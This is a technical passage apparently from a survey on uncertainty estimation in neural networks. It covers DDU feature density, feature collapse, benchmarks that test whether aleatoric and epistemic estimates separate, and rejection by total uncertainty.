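Mukhoti and colleagues made ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs the images from them. They mixed the codes of two different digits and decoded the result. They then sampled several labels for each image from the predicted probabilities of an ensemble trained on MNIST, and used the ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images. Dirty-MNIST combines 60,000 of these ambiguous digits with MNIST's 60,000 training digits, and its test set has 10,000 of each.

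They then trained three networks on it: LeNet, a small early design; VGG-16, a deeper one without residual connections; and a spectrally normalised ResNet-18, which has residual connections. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing Fashion-MNIST clothing images from all the digits, both clean and ambiguous.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
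| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy separated clean digits from ambiguous ones, but it separated ambiguous digits from clothing poorly. The overall AUROC of 0.83 understates this problem because half of the digits are clean and therefore easy to separate from clothing. It is the average of the AUROC for clothing against clean digits and the AUROC for clothing against ambiguous digits. If entropy had ranked every clothing image above every clean digit, it would have ranked a clothing image above an ambiguous digit only 66% of the time.

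Density in the ResNet had the opposite problem. It separated clothing from both kinds of digit almost perfectly, but clean and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. A rule that must recognise all three groups therefore needs both scores.

One network's entropy can't replace the density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two inputs have the same total entropy under an ensemble, but the first has higher mutual information. Total entropy is the sum of the members' average entropy and the mutual information, so the average must be lower on the first input. At least one member is therefore more confident about the input the members disagree about more. In the four-member example from the first section, every member is completely certain about the shoe, so any one of them used alone would give it zero entropy.

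The experiment's setup favours DDU. Clothing looks nothing like digits, the filter had already removed mixtures on which an ensemble disagreed, and ambiguous digits made up half of the training set. If the designers had trained on clean digits only, as people often do after tidying a dataset, a mixture of a 4 and a 9 could have fallen into a sparse region and counted as novel. The density estimate for an ambiguous input depends on how many similar inputs the network has seen.

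Mukhoti and colleagues also tested how the two scores change with more training data. On CIFAR-10, the average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 with 10% of the training set to −325 with all of it, while the average entropy showed no trend (0.32, 0.23 and 0.27 at 10%, 20% and 100%). This is the expected pattern, since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between the negative log density and an ensemble's mutual information, but it is based on only those three training-set sizes.

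In the same test on Dirty-MNIST, the average log density was about −270 trillion with 1% of the data, or about 120 images per class. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so the density depends on whatever numerical correction the software applies. This probably explains the extreme value. The method is therefore poorly suited to cases that combine large feature vectors with small classes.

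### Feature collapse

The low score of LeNet's density in the table suggests *feature collapse*, in which a network gives novel inputs the same features as familiar ones. For example, a digit classifier might tell 1s from 0s only by the width of the dark area. A photograph of a tall, narrow bottle would then get the features of a 1, and no density model could detect that it is novel. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the loss rewards only information that distinguishes the known classes. The Posterior Networks that Shen and colleagues tested had this problem.

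The remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. For a feature extractor $f$ and any two inputs, DDU aims for

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; K_U\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert .$$

The lower limit stops two very different images from sharing the same features. The upper limit stops a tiny change in an image from moving its features far away, which would make familiar images look novel.

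A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c$, the whole layer changes them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.5$, for example, no layer can reduce a distance by more than half. *Spectral normalisation* caps $c$ by shrinking any weight matrix that exceeds a set limit.

On Dirty-MNIST, however, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit on the weights to 3. At $c = 3$ the lower factor $1-c$ is negative, so this argument no longer rules out collapse, and the case for the method is mainly empirical. They also changed parts of the ResNet that discard information. The standard shortcut keeps one pixel in four when it shrinks an image, and they averaged all four instead.

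Their tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that the residual connections matter more than the normalisation. When they used density to detect house numbers, removing spectral normalisation from a large residual network lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.961. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached about 0.89 with or without normalisation, below the 0.928 achieved by the total entropy of a VGG-16 ensemble. The two architectures also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the connections.

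Normalisation mattered more in a harder test. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, as the novel data, density scored 0.831 with normalisation and 0.781 without. Plain softmax entropy scored 0.815 on the same unnormalised network, higher than density did. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a 2022 warning by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-network estimates depends on the architecture and on training choices.

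A designer can check for collapse by comparing the feature densities of held-out familiar inputs with those of inputs known to be novel. If the two ranges of density don't overlap, none of those novel inputs has collapsed onto the familiar ones. Overlap is harder to interpret, because two inputs can have equal densities in different parts of the feature space.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The original case for DDU relied largely on the following comparison. Mukhoti and colleagues trained large residual networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. The ensembles had five members.

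| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of one network | 0.9444 | 0.8939 | 0.8842 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.9786 | 0.9134 | 0.9107 |
| Total entropy of an ensemble | 0.9773 | 0.9213 | 0.9006 |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | 0.9718 | 0.9133 | 0.9090 |

Density clearly beat the softmax entropy of one network. It led the ensemble's total entropy on house numbers by only 0.0013, which is smaller than the margins of error that Mukhoti and colleagues report for the two scores. So one network with a density model detected novel images about as well as the ensemble of five networks did.

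Mutual information, the score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, performed better than total entropy on Tiny-ImageNet but worse on the other two datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images. If nearly all familiar inputs have low aleatoric uncertainty, a high total almost always comes from the epistemic part, and subtracting the aleatoric part helps little.

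The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but newer results on CIFAR-10 agree with it. In the *probly* benchmark, DDU scored 0.899 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.935 on average over four less similar datasets. A plain network scored 0.872 and 0.912, and an ensemble of ten scored 0.901 and 0.928. A method that uses the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class did better than all of these, at 0.918 and 0.952. (DDU's results on ImageNet were less favourable.)

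Low density shows that an input is unusual, but the model may not learn much from it. In *active learning*, where the model picks the examples that people label next, choosing by density worked well in one experiment and badly in another. Mukhoti and colleagues made a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network that picked low-density images reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while one that picked high-entropy images never got much beyond 50%, because it kept choosing ambiguous digits. The *probly* benchmark had the opposite result on a synthetic table of data with five classes. Accuracy averaged 0.693 over the training rounds when examples were chosen by DDU's density, 0.839 when they were chosen by its entropy, and 0.875 when they were chosen at random.

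### Pretrained features

Many designers start from a pretrained network, and they can't add spectral normalisation to it without further training. Mukhoti and colleagues expected that training on very large datasets might produce suitable features anyway. Several recent methods depend on something like this, since they attach an estimator to the unchanged pretrained network.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, replace the network's activation functions with Gaussian processes, models that return a variance along with each value. The values exactly match the original ones, so the predictions don't change, and the variances come from comparing the input with stored activations of nearby training examples. They report that the method detects novel inputs at least as well as strong competing add-ons. It estimates only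 epistemic uncertainty, but a designer could combine it with softmax entropy as the aleatoric estimate. *CUPID* (2026) presents a plug-in module that estimates both kinds, with an added branch that learns to predict the noise in the output for the aleatoric estimate.

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty to estimate from a model's internal features. For models that process both images and text, *FUSE* (2026) estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the spread of the frozen encoder's representations and epistemic uncertainty from the model's responses, then merges the two into one score. DDU and the method of Bergna and colleagues instead estimate epistemic uncertainty from internal features.

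The conflict is sharpest in a method for object detection, by Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*. For each object that a detector finds in a video of pedestrians, they measure how far its features lie from the average of a reference set, adjusted for the usual spread. A large distance under a Gaussian means a low density, so this is close to what DDU uses to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues call it aleatoric, on the grounds that blur and occlusion push features away from the average. Their epistemic score is a weighted sum of three other measurements:

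- how poorly the nearest reference examples surround the object's features
- how few directions those neighbours vary in
- how much the features change from one layer of the network to the next

The two scores had a correlation of 0.048 over 21,324 detections, which Kumar and colleagues take as confirmation that the scores are independent. For other combinations of detector and dataset, the paper reports correlations of 0.011 to 0.082 in one place and as high as 0.197 in another.

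### Why a correlation near zero is weak evidence

A low correlation means that the two scores are not copies of each other, which a two-part rule needs. It does not show that either score measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for. A random number drawn for each image would also have a correlation near zero with any other score. Swapping the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation can't show whether DDU's label for feature distance or Kumar and colleagues' label is correct.

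In this case the low value is also partly built in, because Kumar and colleagues choose the weights of the epistemic score to reduce its correlation with the aleatoric one. With equal weights, the average size of the correlation over 24 combinations of detector and dataset was 0.23, and tuning lowered it to 0.047. Such tuning can work whatever the components measure. Suppose two components on the same scale have correlations of 0.3 and −0.1 with the aleatoric score. Giving the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 0.75 yields

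$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times (-0.1) = 0,$$

even if neither component has anything to do with epistemic uncertainty.

Accurate estimates of the two uncertainties should sometimes be correlated. If rare diseases also tend to produce unclear scans, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rise together, and forcing the correlation between their estimates to zero would distort at least one estimate.

Relating each score to actual errors is more informative. In one video with 2,878 detections, the aleatoric score correlated at 0.48 with how badly the predicted box fitted the object. The epistemic score fell from 0.57 for the smallest detector in one family to 0.24 for the largest, as expected of a measure of what a model has not learned. But the score hardly varied with the quality of the detections. Kumar and colleagues count this as further evidence of independence, though it also makes the score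 of little use for deciding which detections to reject.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, argue that neither correlations nor the detection of novel inputs can show whether an epistemic estimate is correct, because a wrong estimate can pass such tests and a perfect one can fail them. They built prediction tasks from 13 real tabular datasets with artificial targets, so they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and compare 17 methods with it. Most methods tracked the spread of the plausible functions better than the full expected error, because they missed the predictor's own bias.

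The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, one of the two methods closest to the truth, uses the same normalisation as DDU but replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, it detected house numbers no better than softmax entropy, with an AUROC of 0.940. Wizgall and colleagues tested the methods on predicting numbers rather than classes, so their ranking may not apply to image classifiers.

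## Checking whether the two estimates measure different things

Kumar and colleagues' two scores had a correlation near zero, but this did not show what either score measured. Most methods that split one second-order distribution have the opposite problem, because their aleatoric and epistemic estimates rank inputs in nearly the same order. Researchers disagree about whether this means the methods have failed.

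*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea et al., 2026; first circulated in 2024 under another title) defines two properties that separate estimates must have. Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and $u_a$ and $u_e$ their estimates. *Consistency* means that $u_a$ rises with $U_a$ and $u_e$ rises with $U_e$. *Orthogonality* means that $u_a$ does not change when only $U_e$ changes, and $u_e$ does not change when only $U_a$ changes.

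Consistency alone doesn't show that the two estimates measure different things. Suppose a method returns the total, $U_a + U_e$, as both of its estimates. If the true $U_a$ and $U_e$ are independent and have equal variance, the total has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each. The method would then score fairly well when each estimate is tested separately, even though the two estimates are identical.

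A builder can run four kinds of test:

| Test | What it requires | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the two estimates | Inputs without labels | Whether the estimates order inputs differently |
| Comparison with human disagreement | Several human labels per input | Whether the aleatoric estimate finds ambiguous inputs |
| Detection of shifted inputs | Corrupted or foreign inputs | Whether the epistemic estimate finds unfamiliar inputs |
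| Retraining with noisier labels or fewer examples | Compute for many training runs | Whether each estimate responds only to its own kind |

### Rank correlations on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Valdenegro-Toro and Mori drew attention to the problem in 2022, in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, but the evidence at that time was mostly theory and plots. The first large measurement came in 2024, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, who reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they trained a pretrained network for another 50 passes through the data with each method. For CIFAR-10, they trained from scratch. The ImageNet experiments took about a year and a half of computing on a single graphics card.

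Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, among them ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and two evidential networks. Mucsányi and colleagues split each distribution into average entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for all except the shallow ensemble, whose members share one network and differ only in their output layers.

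A different decomposition, which measures how far the members' predictions lie from a central prediction, gave similar correlations, so the result did not depend on using entropy. Adding unfamiliar inputs also did little to separate the two estimates. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet images, the correlations fell only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 the shallow ensemble's estimates became more alike.

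A rank correlation of 0.78 is very different in practice from one of 0.99. If a rule rejects the 10% of inputs with the highest epistemic estimates, and the two estimates follow a bivariate normal distribution, then at 0.99 about 90% of the rejected inputs are also in the top 10% by the aleatoric estimate. Adding a threshold on the aleatoric estimate therefore changes little. At 0.78 the overlap is only about 56%, so the two estimates could lead to quite different rejections, although the correlation doesn't show whether the differences are useful or just noise.

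### Agreement with human disagreement

To check the aleatoric estimates, Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-ReaL, for which several people relabelled the ImageNet test images. They treated the entropy of the votes on each image as its true aleatoric uncertainty and computed the rank correlation between this entropy and each method's score. For each method, they tried up to fourteen ways of turning its output into a score and kept the one that worked best.

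Almost all methods scored between 0.37 and 0.46. Even a perfect method would not reach 1, because the many images with unanimous votes are tied at zero and a method has to put them in some order. Nobody knows the highest possible value. No method stood out, and older ones did about as well as newer ones.

The *Mahalanobis method*, a close relative of DDU, was the outlier at the low end. It measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average in several layers of the network, then combines these distances into one score. This score was practically unrelated to human disagreement, which is an advantage for an epistemic estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the softmax entropy of a plain network as the aleatoric estimate, and the two had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

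Mutual information, by contrast, predicted human disagreement notably well. This could mean that the epistemic estimate partly measures ambiguity, or that epistemic uncertainty really is higher for images on which people disagree. The annotator test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Human votes are also an imperfect reference. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a set of faces that ten people labelled by emotion. Some faces may be truly ambiguous, but others may only have features that are hard to learn to recognise, which would be an epistemic problem. The test's outcome also varies with the dataset. When Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all combinations of method and score by their agreement with human votes, the ranking on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.013 with the ranking on ImageNet, perhaps partly because the two sets of votes came from somewhat different procedures.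 A builder who has read that a method finds ambiguous images in CIFAR-10 therefore knows almost nothing about how it will rank on other images, and should collect several labels for each of at least a few hundred inputs of the kind the classifier will see.

### Detection of shifted inputs

To test the epistemic estimates, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and corrupted ImageNet images. The corruptions, such as noise and blur, were at the second of five severity levels, which lowered accuracy by 27%. They measured how well each method's score separated the corrupted images from the clean ones.

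The Mahalanobis method ranked first, but unlike the others, it was tuned on the corruptions used in the test, at the same severity. It used a sample of clean and corrupted images to learn how to weight the network's layers. At severity three, both kinds of ensemble did better. At severities four and five, the Mahalanobis method did worse than a plain network, although stronger corruption should be easier to detect. The pair with a correlation of 0.15 is a promising design, but its epistemic estimate is tuned to a shift that the designer already knows about.

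DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. Its density score had reached 0.979 on house numbers in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues. A plausible but unconfirmed reason for the poor result is that the tasks differ a lot. House numbers contain none of the objects in CIFAR-10, whereas a slightly blurred dog is still a dog, and a network trained to ignore small blurs will give it nearly the same features as a sharp one.

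Mucsányi and colleagues compared both parts of the entropy split on this task. The aleatoric part was almost always a better detector than mutual information, even though mutual information is supposed to be the epistemic part. When they restricted the shallow ensemble to these two standard parts instead of using its best score, it fell from the best of the twelve to the level of a plain network.

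De Jong and colleagues found much the same with classes the network had never seen. They left one class out of training, tested whether each estimate was higher for that class, and repeated this for every class. They used two image datasets, a small table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. Averaged over the four datasets, an ensemble's aleatoric estimate had an AUROC of 0.743 and its epistemic estimate 0.741. With Monte Carlo dropout on the wine data, the aleatoric estimate had a much higher AUROC than the epistemic one (0.943 against 0.670).

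A high AUROC for the epistemic estimate is evidence of separation only if the aleatoric estimate does clearly worse. Even then, corruption is an awkward test because it can change both kinds of uncertainty. Heavy blur makes a photograph unfamiliar to the classifier and also hides what is in it. Mucsányi and colleagues partly accept this. They stopped using the human votes above corruption severity two because people might have voted differently on the corrupted images.

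### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing the training data. In one experiment, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the examples, because less data should raise epistemic uncertainty without changing aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, they randomly replaced the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and keep epistemic uncertainty roughly the same.

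Since nobody can observe $U_a$ and $U_e$ directly, the error rate stands in for both. If the error rate rises because data are scarce, they attribute the rise to $U_e$, and if it rises because labels are noisy, they attribute it to $U_a$. They then compute the ordinary linear correlation $\rho$ between the error rate and the average of each estimate. The *Uncertainty Disentanglement Error* (UDE) combines four such correlations:

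$$\text{UDE} = \tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

The UDE is 0 when the two estimates are perfectly separated. If a method returns the total uncertainty as both estimates, and that total follows the error rate in both experiments, the first two terms are 0 and the last two are 1, so the UDE is about 0.5. A UDE above 0.5 is therefore worse than not splitting the uncertainty at all.

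They compared two ways of splitting. One is the familiar split into average entropy and mutual information. The other, *Gaussian logits*, goes back to Kendall and Gal. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every class score before the softmax. The average of the variances serves as the aleatoric part and the variance of the means across networks as the epistemic part. To turn each part into a single number, the method draws random class scores around the mean with that variance, applies the softmax, averages the results and takes the entropy. The table gives the average UDE over the same four datasets. (DropConnect switches off single connections instead of whole units, and Flipout learns a bell curve for each weight in the last layers.)

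| Method | Gaussian logits | Entropy and mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.590 | 0.434 |

The entropy split did better in 15 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. The exception was DropConnect on the brain recordings, where it scored 0.811 against 0.638. With Gaussian logits, every average was above 0.5.

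The way Gaussian logits are constructed makes leakage likely, because both estimates start from the same mean scores and differ only in the variance around them. If two classes have equal mean scores, the averaged probabilities are 0.5 each and the entropy is one bit, whichever variance the method uses. An ambiguous input therefore gets the maximum on both estimates even if the networks agree about it perfectly.

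The entropy split passed the consistency tests but not the orthogonality tests. Its epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew, and its aleatoric estimate rose with label noise. But the aleatoric estimate also changed with training set size, even though the images were just as ambiguous as before.

Whether the aleatoric estimate rises or falls with more data depends on the set-up. It rose in the CIFAR-10 experiments of de Jong and colleagues, but fell when Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a larger network. Their ensemble's average aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 with 10% of the training images to 0.084 with all of them, while the epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 to 0.037. One possible cause of the difference is that de Jong and colleagues made more passes through the smaller training sets, a hundred times as many at 1% of the data. Networks that see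 the same few images thousands of times can memorize them and become overconfident, which lowers the entropy of their predictions. A change in the aleatoric estimate in either direction shows that it partly reflects how much data the network was trained on and for how long.

On ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks from scratch. The entropy split had a UDE of 0.248, compared with 0.407 and 0.419 for two alternatives. Nearly all of the entropy split's error came from its aleatoric estimate, whose correlation with the errors caused by scarce data had an absolute value of 0.947. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of only 0.015 with the errors caused by label noise, and de Jong and colleagues conclude that this estimate is both consistent and orthogonal.

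That conclusion needs more data. To save compute, they used only four levels of label noise and one run, so each correlation rests on four points. With so few points, two independent, normally distributed quantities are as likely to show a correlation near 0.9 as one near 0. A linear correlation can also miss a real effect of label noise. If the epistemic estimate at four evenly spaced noise levels were 1, 2, 2 and 1, the correlation would be exactly zero, although the estimate doubles and then falls back. Something similar may have happened here, since on CIFAR-10 the epistemic estimate fell once all labels were random.

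Nor does label noise leave epistemic uncertainty entirely unchanged. If a network had to estimate a label's probability $p$ from $n$ similar examples, the variance of the estimate would be $p(1-p)/n$. That is about $0.01/n$ for $p = 0.99$ and $0.24/n$ for $p = 0.6$. Noisier labels leave more to learn from the same number of images, so a correct epistemic estimate based on variance should rise somewhat. (Under log loss the effect is weaker.)

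De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned a three-member ensemble on CIFAR-10, starting every member from the same ImageNet weights. Its UDE was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for training from scratch. The epistemic estimates were small, presumably because the members had so much in common, and both estimates rose and fell with the error rate, almost regardless of what caused the errors. Pretraining may also help explain the high correlations on ImageNet, since Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained weights there too. It can't be the whole explanation, because their CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights and had equally high correlations.

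The full set of experiments takes dozens of training runs, but using four levels of each change instead of ten altered the UDE by no more than about 0.05. A builder can also use the UDE to adjust a method. For one network with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, the UDE was lowest at a dropout rate of 0.6, but accuracy began to fall above 0.5.

The UDE's biggest limitation for rejection is that it uses averages over a whole test set, while a rejection rule has to compare individual inputs. Label noise could raise the average aleatoric estimate without changing the average epistemic estimate, even if the two estimates rank the inputs within each test set in the same order. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on averages may not be enough.

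### Are the true uncertainties correlated too?

Mucsányi and colleagues interpret the correlations they found between the two estimates as a failure of the decompositions. De Jong and colleagues object that if $U_a$ and $U_e$ are themselves correlated, good estimates of them must be correlated too. Paplhám and colleagues support the same objection with measurements. They point out that a predictor may make most of its errors on ambiguous inputs, in which case a high correlation accurately describes the data.

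Mucsányi and colleagues recognized that some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and a network has fewer chances to learn about them. To find out how much, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of the human votes and kept each method's own epistemic estimate. The highest rank correlation was 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The two estimates had correlations of 0.78 and above, so the researchers concluded that the excess came from the decompositions.

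Paplhám and colleagues also used human votes to measure aleatoric uncertainty, with about fifty votes per image for the CIFAR-10 test set (a collection called CIFAR-10H). They measured epistemic uncertainty as the regret, using the distribution of votes as the true label probabilities. Under log loss, the median rank correlation between the two across the methods they tested was 0.87. They also used eight smaller image collections, including plankton, trees and bones, with labels from several people for each image. On these collections, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.62 for networks trained on the full distribution of votes, and reached 0.68 for networks trained on one label per image.

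On CIFAR-10, then, the two groups have 0.39 and 0.87 for what sounds like the same quantity, and both took the aleatoric side from human votes. The difference lies mainly in what they count as epistemic. Two images and a network trained on single labels show how far apart the measures can be:

| | Clear image | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes (cat, dog) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Network's prediction | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.95, 0.05) |
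| Entropy of the votes, in nats | 0 | 0.67 |
| Log-loss regret, in nats | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Zero-one regret | 0 | 0 |

The network is overconfident about the ambiguous image, so its regret is high where the votes are split. If every member of an ensemble makes this same prediction, their disagreement is zero for both images. Mucsányi and colleagues would then count no epistemic uncertainty, while Paplhám and colleagues would count 0.56 nats, which is the bias that all members share.

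Mucsányi and colleagues measured this bias separately, in an appendix. Its rank correlation with the entropy of the votes was between 0.45 and 0.52 on ImageNet and above 0.59 on CIFAR-10 for every method. They call the CIFAR-10 result a fundamental limit on separating these two quantities with any estimator. So their data already provided evidence of a stronger connection than one would infer from 0.39.

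The correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are imperfect measures of how closely the true quantities are related, because they depend on estimates whose quality is in doubt. If a method's epistemic estimate is mostly noise, it will correlate weakly with the human votes even if the true quantities are closely related. If the estimate partly reflects ambiguity, the correlation will be too high.

The 0.87 is probably too high, because chance variation in the votes affects both quantities. Suppose fifty people label a clear photograph of a cat and one of them presses the wrong key. The entropy of the votes rises from 0 to 0.10 nats, and for a network that gives the cat a probability of 0.999, the measured regret also rises, from 0.001 to 0.04 nats. CIFAR-10 has many clear images, so single mistakes like this can change the ranking considerably.

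The correlation of 0.87 also depends on the loss. Under zero-one loss, the correlation between the true components on the same dataset is only 0.22. As in the table, most images have a zero-one regret of zero, and these ties limit the correlation. Still, a designer who only counts errors would be wrong to assume that the two true components nearly coincide.

A simple model shows how much of the correlation between estimates the true components can explain. If each estimate equals its target plus an error that is unrelated to everything else, then

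$$\rho(u_a,u_e) = \rho(u_a,U_a)\;\rho(U_a,U_e)\;\rho(U_e,u_e).$$

With a true correlation of 0.87 and estimates that each have a correlation of 0.7 with their target, the estimates would have a correlation of only 0.43. Even perfect estimates could not exceed 0.87. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Paplhám and colleagues, 8 of the 14 methods did, with the evidential network at 0.999. Values that high suggest that the two estimates share their errors, which is unsurprising when both come from the same predictions. (The formula holds for linear correlation and only approximately for ranks, and 0.87 is a median, so the true value for a particular method may be higher.)

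Paplhám and colleagues are therefore right that a high correlation does not prove failure, and on CIFAR-10 it is weak evidence. In their experiments, an ordinary ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.77, which is below that of the true components. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence of failure. The highest correlation measured there between human disagreement and either disagreement or bias is 0.52, while the correlations between the estimates start at 0.78. Regret combines disagreement and bias and could correlate more closely with human disagreement than either one does, but nobody has reported that correlation for ImageNet. De Jong and colleagues claim too much when they call a high correlation on ImageNet a sign of a well-calibrated model, because their own proof implies that a method that returns the total twice would also have a high correlation.

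A low correlation isn't a reliable guide either. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a later version of the Posterior Network had the lowest correlation, −0.625. Its epistemic estimate scored 1.86 on a scale where 0 means ordering the inputs perfectly by their true regret and 1 means ordering them randomly, so it did worse than random. The evidential network had a correlation of 0.999 and the best score, 0.15. This was possible because true risk and true regret order the images in this dataset almost identically, so one good score can rank the images by either.

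### What a builder can still learn

Retraining remains the most informative of the four tests because the builder deliberately breaks the connection between the two kinds of uncertainty. If the aleatoric estimate changes when only the amount of data has changed, a natural correlation can't explain it. To judge the estimates on individual inputs, a builder needs repeated human labels and a dataset on which the true components differ. Two of the small collections come close, one of pig photographs, with a correlation of −0.16, and one of trees, with 0.15. For such data, Paplhám and colleagues' Pareto gap measures how well the two estimates work together.

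Rank correlation is still worth computing first, since it needs no labels or training. If it is 0.99 on the inputs the classifier will receive, a second threshold is of little use, whether the method or the data is responsible. But a standard test set of digits contains no novel inputs such as shoes, and estimates that agree on familiar images may differ on a mixture of ambiguous and novel ones. The builder should therefore compute the correlation on such a mixture, and also check whether the difference between the two estimates separates the ambiguous inputs from the novel ones. A method that returns the total uncertainty as both estimates would fail that check, because the difference would always be zero.

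## Comparing each component with total uncertainty

Someone building a rejection rule from aleatoric and epistemic estimates can first test each estimate alone against their total. The result depends on whether the rule should reject mistakes on familiar inputs, novel inputs or both.

### Mistakes on familiar inputs

If all errors are equally bad, the exact total uncertainty is the ideal score. In practice the total is an estimate, so one of its components might do better. Hofman and colleagues tested this with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. One forest used map data to predict the type of trees on a patch of land (CoverType), and the other predicted the rank of a poker hand from its five cards (Poker Hand). For each 20-tree forest, they computed total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty under three losses, then ranked 10,000 test inputs by each of the nine scores.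 The table gives the error rate on the accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage and three runs.

| Dataset | Loss used for the split | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverType | Log | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |
| CoverType | Brier | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| CoverType | Zero-one | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Poker Hand | Log | 0.171 | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| Poker Hand | Brier | 0.159 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
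| Poker Hand | Zero-one | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.193 |

Total uncertainty beat both of its components in every row, and also did so when Hofman and colleagues judged the accepted predictions by log loss or Brier loss instead of counting errors.

The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of component. On CoverType, entropy (the total under log loss) did worse than the zero-one aleatoric part and about as well as the zero-one epistemic part. Comparing the components only with entropy could suggest that a component beats the total, although the zero-one total did better than all three. When log loss was the measure of success, it mattered less whether the uncertainty measure used the same loss, since the Brier total did as well as entropy.

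The Poker Hand results also show that a component can be useful without measuring what its name suggests. The five cards determine the rank of the hand, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The forest's aleatoric estimate is still positive, because many branches of its trees end in a group of hands with different ranks. Used alone, this estimate was the worst zero-one score. But adding it to the epistemic part, which measures disagreement between trees, lowered the average error rate from 0.193 to 0.156, so it contained information about the forest's mistakes that the epistemic part did not.

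For images, the gap between total and epistemic uncertainty can be much smaller. Schweighofer and colleagues tested ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and Tiny-ImageNet, then repeated the test with ten samples from Monte Carlo dropout and from the Laplace approximation. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged prediction on accepted images, in percent, as a mean over the four datasets and over coverage levels from 50% to 100%.

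| Score | Ensemble | Dropout | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction (total) | 90.23 | 86.97 | 86.96 |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 90.11 | 86.94 | 86.83 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 90.07 | 85.77 | 86.37 |
| Entropy of one ordinary network | 89.20 | 87.24 | 87.35 |
| Random rejection | 83.02 | 79.30 | 79.36 |

With the ensemble, rejecting by any of the three parts of the split raised accuracy by about seven points over random rejection, and the results differed by at most 0.16 points. One would expect this if the parts rank familiar images in nearly the same order. With dropout, using mutual information instead of total uncertainty lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

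With dropout and the Laplace approximation, the entropy of the original trained network detected errors better than total uncertainty or either component did, even when the errors were those of the averaged prediction. Anyone using either method should therefore include that entropy in the comparison.

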